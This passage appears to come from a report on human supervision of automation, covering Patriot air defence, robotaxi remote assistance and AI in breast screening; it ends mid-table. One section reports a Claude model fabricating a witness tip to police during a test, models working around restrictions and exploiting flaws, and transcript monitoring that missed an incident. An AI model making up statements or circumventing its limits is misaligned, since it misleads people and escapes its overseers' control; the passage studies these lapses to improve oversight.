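The rule of one intervention per map probably exaggerated the harm of acting early. Novices who intervened before the robot got stuck could not intervene again when it did, whereas a real supervisor could. The analysis also seems to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, which may make the differences look more certain than they are. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that five experienced operators is a small group.

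Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask when it needed help. That would spare them the judgement they were worst at, but again the robot couldn't ask for help with errors it doesn't detect.

### More automation and harder failures

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined this pattern across many kinds of work in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if the computer did more of any stage of the work, or if it took over later stages, such as choosing and carrying out an action. More automation improved performance while everything worked, and usually reduced people's workload. When the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse and had less situation awareness. Researchers nicknamed this trade-off the "lumberjack" effect, because taller trees fall harder.

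The damage was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the minefield, this happens when the AI goes from labelling the roads to also choosing which one to take. People who choose the road themselves have to keep track of where the vehicle is and what the alternatives are. If they only watch the AI choose, they can lose track of both, and they need that knowledge most when the AI chooses badly.

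The result doesn't mean that designers should automate less. More automation is worthwhile on average if

time saved on a normal trip × share of normal trips > extra loss in a failure × share of trips with a failure

If automation saves ten minutes on a normal trip and makes a failure 1,000 minutes worse, it saves time overall as long as failures occur on fewer than about one trip in a hundred. Where a failure can kill, the extra loss may be so large that almost no time saving justifies it. The meta-analysis shows the direction of the trade-off, but a designer also needs to know the size of the normal gain and of the extra loss in a failure.

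In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had licensed nuclear operators work in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. They doubt that results from simple laboratory tasks carry over to trained crews running complicated plants. Such crews have procedures, colleagues and years of practice with the equipment, any of which might protect them.

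Both findings could be right for different people. Drivers of ordinary cars are closer to the laboratory volunteers than to a nuclear crew. They have little training in supervising automation and no colleague checking the same screen, and they often have something else to look at. Military operators fall somewhere in between, depending on their training. Failures also vary more in real plants than in experiments, where the automation usually fails in one planned way, so neither line of research covers the surprises supervisors may face.

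### A veto measured in seconds

A veto gives the supervisor a deadline, so all the steps of a takeover have to fit into the window.

US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The two cases involved different firing modes, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018).

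In the Tornado case, the battery's crew authorised the shot. The software had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado sent back no signal identifying it as friendly, probably because of an equipment fault. The battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have exposed the mistake. Their training had focused on recognising threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. The Tornado's track had met the criteria for classifying missiles and the rules for firing at them, and the board criticised both.

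In Scharre's account of the F/A-18 case, the system was set to fire automatically, but its launchers were on standby, which kept it from firing. When what looked like an incoming ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but because the system was in automatic mode, it launched the missiles once the launchers were ready.

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies human supervision of automation, wrote in 2006 that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The board's figure of one minute may describe a different interval or engagement. Ten seconds is three times as long as an average takeover in a car, but a driver can look through the windscreen, while a Patriot operator sees a symbol that the software has already labelled. To check the label, the operator needs evidence from elsewhere, such as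 from another unit by radio, and ten seconds is hardly enough time to make the call.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published a review of the Patriot's performance. It found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that air-defence units shared too little information. It also found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. The board called for more operator involvement and control.

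The board noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many more friendly flights than missiles, even a low error rate could make most missile warnings false. If the software had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false warnings alongside the nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every warning would have been wrong about four times out of five.

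The designers made the Patriot so automatic because an attack with many missiles may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. A missed missile could kill many more people than were aboard either aircraft. The Tornado case also shows that human approval alone would not have solved the problem, since the crew had a decision to make and made the wrong one because they lacked the information they needed. A link to another radar would probably have helped them more than a different firing mode.

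### Review after the fact

The latest moment at which a person can act is after the system has finished. Reviewing the log adds no delay to the task, and how many repeats it prevents depends on how quickly somebody finds the problem:

harmful actions before correction = harmful actions per day × days until someone finds and fixes the fault

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page described a real killing and had a form for witnesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.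 Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip for 72 days, until 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, and published its report two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

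The tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to the police in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter acted as a second check in series, though nobody had installed it for this purpose. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent more than two months on a witness who didn't exist before Anthropic's review reached the case.

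Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour: submitting sensitive forms, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. In most of them, according to the report, the model met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping. A supervisor watching live might have recognised this pattern from the first failed attempt, before the workaround, while someone reading the log would see both only after they had happened.

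Finding a few bad actions among millions of records is itself a vigilance task, and there are too many records for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this problem in a separate review of cases where Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. An AI-led search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, staff came across that set while collecting records for an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

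Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but a Claude model was checking the work of Claude models, and related models can miss the same problems.

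Random sampling would be too slow on its own. If one run in 10,000 contains a harmful action and people read a random 1 percent of runs, they will find the first case after a million runs on average, when about 100 harmful runs have already happened. A search for particular actions, such as every form sent to an outside website, can find them much sooner, but only if someone has thought of that action in advance. The instructions for the July test had the same weakness, since they covered purchases and logins but not forms.

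After the police case, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

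## The vehicle calls a distant human for help

A taxi company that put a supervisor in every driverless car would save little on labour. Waymo, the leading US operator of driverless taxis, uses remote assistance instead. The car drives itself and contacts a person in an operations centre when it meets a situation it can't resolve, such as an unusual road closure. That person usually spends only seconds on the request and can then help another car.

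### From question to answer

Seven companies described their systems in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. The details differ, but a typical call goes like this:

1. The vehicle meets something ambiguous. It stops, slows down or carries on cautiously.
2. It sends a request with its camera views, and sometimes a proposed plan.
3. Software assigns the request to a free helper.
4. The helper answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
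5. The vehicle compares the advice with what its sensors show at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.

Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, compared its helpers to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Motional's helpers can approve a car's plan or replace it, for instance with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. In an example from Waymo's letter, a helper suggested a path and the car let a cyclist pass before taking it.

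Only some calls hold the vehicle up. Waymo told Markey that its cars keep making decisions while they wait and settle the vast majority of requests before a helper answers, so in those cases the helper is an optional adviser. But a car that asks for confirmation at a dark traffic light waits for the answer, as Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The helper is then an approver, and the car loses time whenever all the helpers are busy.

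### Advice, remote driving and a person on board

In remote driving, or teleoperation, the distant person works the steering and brakes over a data link. A safety operator sits in the vehicle and can take over directly, if they notice the problem in time. The three arrangements fail in different ways:

| | Safety operator on board | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the motion | The vehicle, until the operator takes over | The vehicle | The distant human |
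| Waiting time | None in normal driving | Usually seconds, but longer if all helpers are busy | The time to connect, then slow driving |
| If the data link fails | The operator can still act | The vehicle pulls over or stops | The human loses control and the vehicle must stop itself |
| Worst outcome | A crash at full speed because the operator reacted too late | The vehicle follows a wrong answer into danger, or a whole fleet stalls in traffic | The human steers into something |

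A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and each command takes time to reach the car. If the video and the command each take 150 milliseconds to arrive, a car at 30 m/s (about 67 mph) travels 9 metres before even an instant reaction takes effect. At 10 mph it travels 1.3 metres. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance.

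Tesla lets its helpers drive a car as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. Remote drivers have crashed its cars at least three times, according to Electrek (2026). In July 2025, one took over a car that wouldn't move forward, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. The federal road safety agency's record of that crash, NHTSA (2026), lists property damage and no injuries. Both cars had a safety monitor on board but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026). The third crash was in Houston.

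Three of Tesla's 22 crash reports involve remote driving, which presumably covers a tiny part of the distance its cars travel. This comparison is a little unfair to the remote drivers because they take over cars that are already in awkward places. The speed limit probably kept the damage small, since a car at 9 mph has about an eleventh of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph.

### What the companies disclose

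Markey asked all seven companies how often their vehicles call for help, and none of them gave a figure. They were more open about other matters, in their letters or in later answers to Markey's staff:

| Company | Helpers on duty | One-way network delay | Can a helper drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70, for over 3,000 vehicles | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from the Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for clearing a traffic lane |
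| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Nuro | Not given | 200 ms | No |
| May Mobility | Not given | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Not given | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back | No |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | No |

When Waymo wrote to Markey in February, it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. It said a car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the helper takes to study the scene.

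Markey's office criticises Waymo for using helpers in the Philippines, partly because of the longer network delay. The distance adds about a fifth of a second to a round trip, which matters little when the whole exchange takes several seconds. The scene can change a lot in those seconds wherever the helper sits, so when the advice arrives, the vehicle has to check it against its current sensor data.

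Waymo's published figures allow a rough estimate of how far its fleet drives per hour of helper time, but they don't show how often the cars request help. In a public statement, Waymo (2026) said that its cars drive over four million miles a week. Seventy helpers on duty around the clock together work 11,760 hours a week, so the fleet drives about 340 miles for each hour a helper works. If helpers spent half their time on 30-second requests, each would handle 60 an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles driven. If they spent a twentieth of their time on requests, each would handle six an hour, or one for every 57 miles.

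Waymo argues that the number of requests is "not material", because its cars resolve most of them without help. That is a fair objection to counting every request, but Waymo could publish how often a car had to wait for an answer. Motional reported only the change in its mix of requests, with unusual stationary obstacles causing about 90 percent in 2022 and about 6 percent now. These percentages don't show whether the total has fallen, and the remaining requests may be harder.

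### How many vehicles one person can serve

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to two quantities. Activity time is how long a robot works effectively before it needs another instruction, and interaction time is how long the human spends giving one:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

A related version uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far:

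fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a taxi drives for 29 minutes between calls and each call takes one minute, the fan-out, or the number of taxis one human can support, is 29 ÷ 1 + 1 = 30. The extra 1 is the taxi that the human is helping now.

This calculation leaves out the time a vehicle spends waiting for help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the time a vehicle waits because the operator is busy and the time it waits because the operator has lost track of the situation. If each adds a minute to the taxi's call, the fan-out falls to 29 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 11. In the paper's drone simulation, including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when drones were highly automated and needed help only in exceptional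 cases, predicted capacity fell by 36 percent. When a taxi calls for help, the helper doesn't have to notice the problem, but still starts out knowing nothing about the scene.

Fan-out is an upper limit, and a company that staffed for it would have long delays. A helper with 30 of these taxis is busy every minute, which works only if calls arrive at perfectly regular intervals. If they arrive at random, the queue grows without limit, as the earlier queue formula shows. With 15 taxis, the helper is busy half the time. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation on fan-out, finds that the older models overestimate how many robots one person can handle. One reason is that neglect time doesn't separate how long a robot can work alone from how people behave.

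Sharing helpers across the fleet shortens waits. If a single helper is busy half the time, half the calls have to wait. With ten helpers and ten times as many cars, each helper is just as busy, but fewer than 4 percent of calls have to wait, according to the standard model for random calls. With 70 helpers at that workload, a car would hardly ever wait. Waymo had about 43 vehicles per helper in February. If all of them were on the road and the helpers were busy half the time, each car could use about 42 seconds of help an hour on average. The fleet has since grown to nearly 4,000 cars, according to Entrepreneur, and more cars per helper would leave less time for each car.

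The advantage of a pool of remote operators depends on cars calling for help independently of one another, and cars that run the same software in the same city may not do so.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. The first traffic lights went dark around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, their requests for confirmation rose well above normal and helpers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park the cars or return them to its depots.

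According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96 percent of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark junction, more than three-quarters of the crossings went ahead without a long stop. The failures would have caused little trouble if they had been scattered over a month, but they blocked one part of the city on one evening.

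The same number of calls can produce very different waits, depending on how close together they arrive. Suppose each of the 829 cars asks one question, each answer takes 30 seconds, and 70 helpers are free. If the questions are spread evenly over two hours, they keep three or four helpers busy. If they all arrive within a minute, the last car gets its answer after about six minutes. The waiting cars hold up traffic and may cause other cars to stop and ask for help. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Helpers may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult in a system that treats each call separately.

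Emergency dispatchers trying to clear the streets also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The county transport authority, SFCTA, recorded that Waymo apologised at a city hearing and blamed the surge in requests for both the hotline delays and the slow answers to its cars.

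Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The cars behaved as Waymo intended, but Waymo had also chosen to have them request human confirmation. It introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

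Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests for help with dark traffic lights, and can mark a whole area as being without power. Its cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This shortens the queue by removing the human check. That makes sense if the cars handle dark junctions well, because asking for help holds a car up longer when the queue is long. But if a car misjudges a junction, nobody will have a chance to correct it.

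The new setting also covers only power cuts. KQED (2026) reported that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours.

A fleet can also stall because its own systems fail, rather than because it has too few helpers. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that police suspected a system failure and that nobody was injured. One passenger spent nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road with lorries passing on both sides. He filmed the car's help line repeatedly hanging up on him, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

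### When the helper is wrong

A quick answer can do more harm than a slow one. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary record, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

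The car had correctly stopped, so it would have been safer if nobody had answered. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the helper replied. Seeing other cars pass may have misled the helper, but the board has not yet determined the cause.

The helper may have had a poor view or answered carelessly. Markey's office asks whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture, but neither a missing licence nor a delay is a likely explanation. Waymo's helpers without US licences work in the Philippines. Its US centres have a typical delay of 150 milliseconds, and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car set off.

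The case also shows a limit to the vehicle's ability to reject advice. A car can refuse to follow a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist there. The Austin car asked about the bus because it couldn't settle the question itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A check for obstacles would not have stopped it either, because it could drive past the bus without hitting anything.

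Software was also part of the problem. Waymo had told regulators in December it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after its cars passed school buses. The Austin car made the same mistake a month later, this time with a human contributing to the error.

### Who is in charge

The companies argue that safety doesn't depend on the helper, because the vehicle always controls its own motion. Aurora wrote that if no helper responds, its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox wrote that its taxis would not act on advice that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The best evidence for this position is Waymo's crash record. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have in the same areas, and that figure includes any such crashes that helpers caused.

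But a crash record doesn't include a blocked fire engine or a car that passes a school bus without hitting a child. Pulling over also requires a place to do it, which the passenger on the Wuhan ring road didn't have. Markey's office similarly says that a vehicle may need advice to reach a safe place.

How much safety depends on helpers is hard to judge because the companies withhold the relevant figures. If Waymo's cars relied on a helper's answer once every 100 miles, they would act on 40,000 answers a week, and an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce 40 mistakes a week. If they relied on an answer only once every 10,000 miles, the same error rate would produce about one mistake every two and a half weeks.

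Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. How tiring a shift is depends on how many calls come in, so the longer shift may not be more tiring. Zoox tracks how busy its helpers are and takes taxis out of service if there are too many calls, which would limit a surge as long as the company acts before the cars are stuck.

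In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and found that it followed the industry's guidelines. Waymo still had a backlog that December, so an operator can pass such an audit without being ready for a surge.

Senator Edward J. Markey called for a federal investigation and said he would introduce a bill setting standards for helpers' location and qualifications, network delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). California already requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Waymo at first withheld its count for the power cut, published it three weeks later, and still claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly reports.

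## Who judges first: evidence from medicine

A remote helper has seconds to respond to a stopped car, but a breast-screening scan can wait for days. This gives two people time to read the scan separately and colleagues time to settle any disagreement. Researchers have tried AI at several points in this process, so breast screening provides unusually good evidence of how the human's position affects workload and errors.

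Radiologists examine X-ray images of each breast (mammograms) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. A recall that finds no cancer is a false alarm. Doctors often discover a missed cancer as an *interval cancer*, meaning one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Some interval cancers are new tumours that were not visible on the mammogram.

### One scan, six arrangements

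Suppose a scan shows a small tumour. The first radiologist overlooks it, but the AI rates the scan as highly suspicious. The last column shows what happens if the AI rates the scan as normal instead.

| Arrangement | What happens to the scan | If the AI had rated it as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | A second radiologist reads it separately and may find the tumour | The same, as there is no AI |
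| AI as second reader | The AI and the radiologist disagree, so other people decide | The woman gets the all-clear |
| AI sorts scans | Two radiologists read it, with the AI's mark on the tumour | Only the first radiologist reads it, and misses the tumour |
| AI tags normal scans and warns about suspicious ones | The radiologist calls it normal, then sees a warning and reconsiders | A second radiologist still reads it, but may see a "normal" tag first |
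| AI clears normal scans alone | Radiologists read it, because the AI hasn't cleared it | Nobody reads it |
| AI alone | The AI recalls the woman | Nobody reads it |

With two human readers working as checks in series, a woman is cleared immediately only if both call her scan normal. Most of the AI arrangements save time by removing one reader from scans the AI rates as normal, so they are weakest when the AI and the remaining reader miss the same tumour.

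### Sorting scans in a randomised trial

The strongest evidence comes from the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial, published in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) covers 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

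*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about nine scans in ten went to a single reader. With two readers for the rest, the average was about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, a drop of about 45 percent. This is consistent with the 44 percent fall in reading workload given in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported | Two human readers |
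|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(The first row follows from the next two.)

The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would let more cancers through. The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers per woman, but chance could explain the difference, since the data fit anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, and the result rules out a larger one.

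Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, and a gap of 65 in the totals is larger than chance would usually produce. Double reading would probably have found many of the extra cancers at the next screening. Others may be cases of *overdiagnosis*, tumours that would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity, so the 80.5 percent figure may slightly overstate the AI's performance.

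Recall rates were nearly the same in both groups. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found that 2.2 percent of the AI group and 2.0 percent of the other group were recalled, and that the false-alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both. The trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so it can't show which of them helped radiologists find more cancers.

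### A warning after the radiologist's own verdict

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two readers still examined every scan. The AI software tagged clearly normal scans before the radiologist opened them. For the most suspicious scans, it showed nothing unless the radiologist called the scan normal. It then displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

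Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The warning appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, and 204 of those had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 warnings, which is worth a few minutes of extra reading.

But PRAIM was observational. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and some used it for scans tagged normal and then switched to another program for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a useful zoom function. Eisemann and colleagues therefore adjusted for who read each scan and how the AI had tagged it. The adjustment made a large difference. Before it, the AI group had a smaller advantage in detection (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000) and more recalls than the other group (44.5 against 38.4). The recall result depends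 much more on the adjustment than the gain in detection does, and the gain is easier to believe because MASAI also found one.

More than half of PRAIM's extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still inside the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. The 2025 paper has no figures for interval cancers, so it can't show how many of the extra detections prevented a later diagnosis.

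Denmark's programme reported a larger improvement after it introduced AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, recalls fell by about a fifth, and reading workload fell by a third. These figures are also observational, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

### What reading the "normal" scans achieves

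Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, which made up 56.7 percent of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI (it was 17.6 percent higher when people read every scan), and recalls would have been 15 percent lower.

In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal. At two readings per scan and an average of 39 seconds per reading, this comes to about 168 hours for each cancer. The same readings led to 1,885 recalls of women who had no cancer, or about 94 for each cancer found. A screening programme with plenty of radiologists might accept the extra work and recalls, but one with a long waiting list might save more lives by using those hours to screen more women.

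AI alone would save still more time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's AI with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The AI flagged 54.1 percent of the cancers found within 39 months, and the human flagged 43.7 percent. The AI would also have recalled about 57 of every 1,000 women without cancer, compared with 48 for the human. When the researchers ran the AI in the background at 12 screening sites, the new scans differed enough from the old ones that the AI's threshold needed adjusting. A human reader might notice such a change after a few days of odd results, but with AI alone, somebody has to monitor for it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, found good support for AI as a second reader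 but not as a replacement for radiologists.

### Seventeen arrangements on the same scans

Comparing MASAI with PRAIM is difficult because the countries, AI systems and women all differed. The GEMINI study in Aberdeen avoided this problem by comparing 17 arrangements on the same 10,889 women. As de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, explain, every woman had ordinary double reading while the AI ran in the background. If the AI flagged a scan that the human readers had cleared, people looked at it again. The researchers simulated the arrangements that would have removed a human reading. Four of them show the range, compared with double reading:

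| Arrangement | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds a further check after two humans (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI replaces the second human if it and the first both say "normal" | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| AI replaces the second human whenever it agrees with the first | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| The first two combined | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The combination outperforms double reading on these three measures. But the 10.4 percent is only 11 cancers, and the saving falls from 31 to 19 percent if three people review each extra flag instead of one. The simulation also assumes that the first reader behaves the same when no second person will look at the scan.

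Real people can also reduce the AI's advantage by overruling it. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past scans from 45,602 women at two London centres. The AI replaced the second reader, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated the cases that needed a final decision.

Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4 percent of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15.4 percent for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8 and 5.9 percent, so arbitration had dismissed most of these cancers flagged in the AI arm. Over all the scans in that arm, arbitration removed about 3,900 false alarms and dismissed about 117 cancers, or 33 false alarms for each cancer. Some of those dismissals were understandable, because the AI had marked the wrong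 place for 36 of the 84 dismissed cancers whose AI marks the researchers could check.

Arbitration also used up some of the time saved. The AI halved the number of ordinary readings on scans it could process, but arbitrations rose by 22 percent at one centre and 142 percent at the other. At the second centre, people had previously arbitrated only disagreements. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the total time saving was 40 percent.

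A randomised comparison would be more convincing than either study. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Britain's EDITH trial will test whether AI can replace the second reader, with a planned 700,000 women at 30 sites. The trial was about to start recruiting in November 2026, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix*.

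### What the AI's answer does to the reader

Arrangements with the same human and the same AI can also differ in who judges first. Radiologists are prone to *anchoring*, which *Why we still miss breast cancers* defines as staying fixed on an initial diagnosis despite conflicting information. It often comes from relying too much on an earlier report, and an AI's answer can have the same effect. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first may stop searching sooner after a "normal" tag, or study a marked spot closely and neglect the rest of the breast.

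A reader who judges first has to search the whole scan, and their answer is independent of the AI's, so a disagreement between the two is a useful sign that one of them has made a mistake. This order requires a full human reading of every scan. In PRAIM, scans tagged normal took 39 seconds on average and the others took 67, although the gap is partly because normal scans are easier to read.

PRAIM used both orders. The "normal" tag came before the reading and could save time on more than half of the scans. The warning came after the reading, on the scans where a miss would do the most harm. Scans with a warning took a median of 99 seconds, compared with 30 for scans with neither a tag nor a warning. The warning appeared for fewer than one woman in a hundred, so the extra 69 seconds add only about 0.6 seconds per woman screened.

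The tag may have caused some anchoring. Among scans that the AI rated as normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 women in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the group without AI. The counts are small (20 and 25 cancers), and the radiologists chose which scans to read with AI. They recalled slightly more of these women in the AI group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had become less careful.

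In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw grades supposedly suggested by an AI, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly 82 and 46 percent of the time. This was strong early evidence of automation bias in mammography, but the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so we can't tell how the radiologists would have done without any.

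*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* adds that comparison for brain scans. Nine readers judged 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both with and without it. Because there were so few readers, the experts' rate may have stayed the same partly by chance.

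*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of judging order. Four radiologists each read scans from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each scan, they first saw marks from either an AI or another radiologist, chosen at random, and could then accept, remove or add to them.

| Who read first | First reader's accuracy | Accuracy after the second reader |
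|---|---|---|
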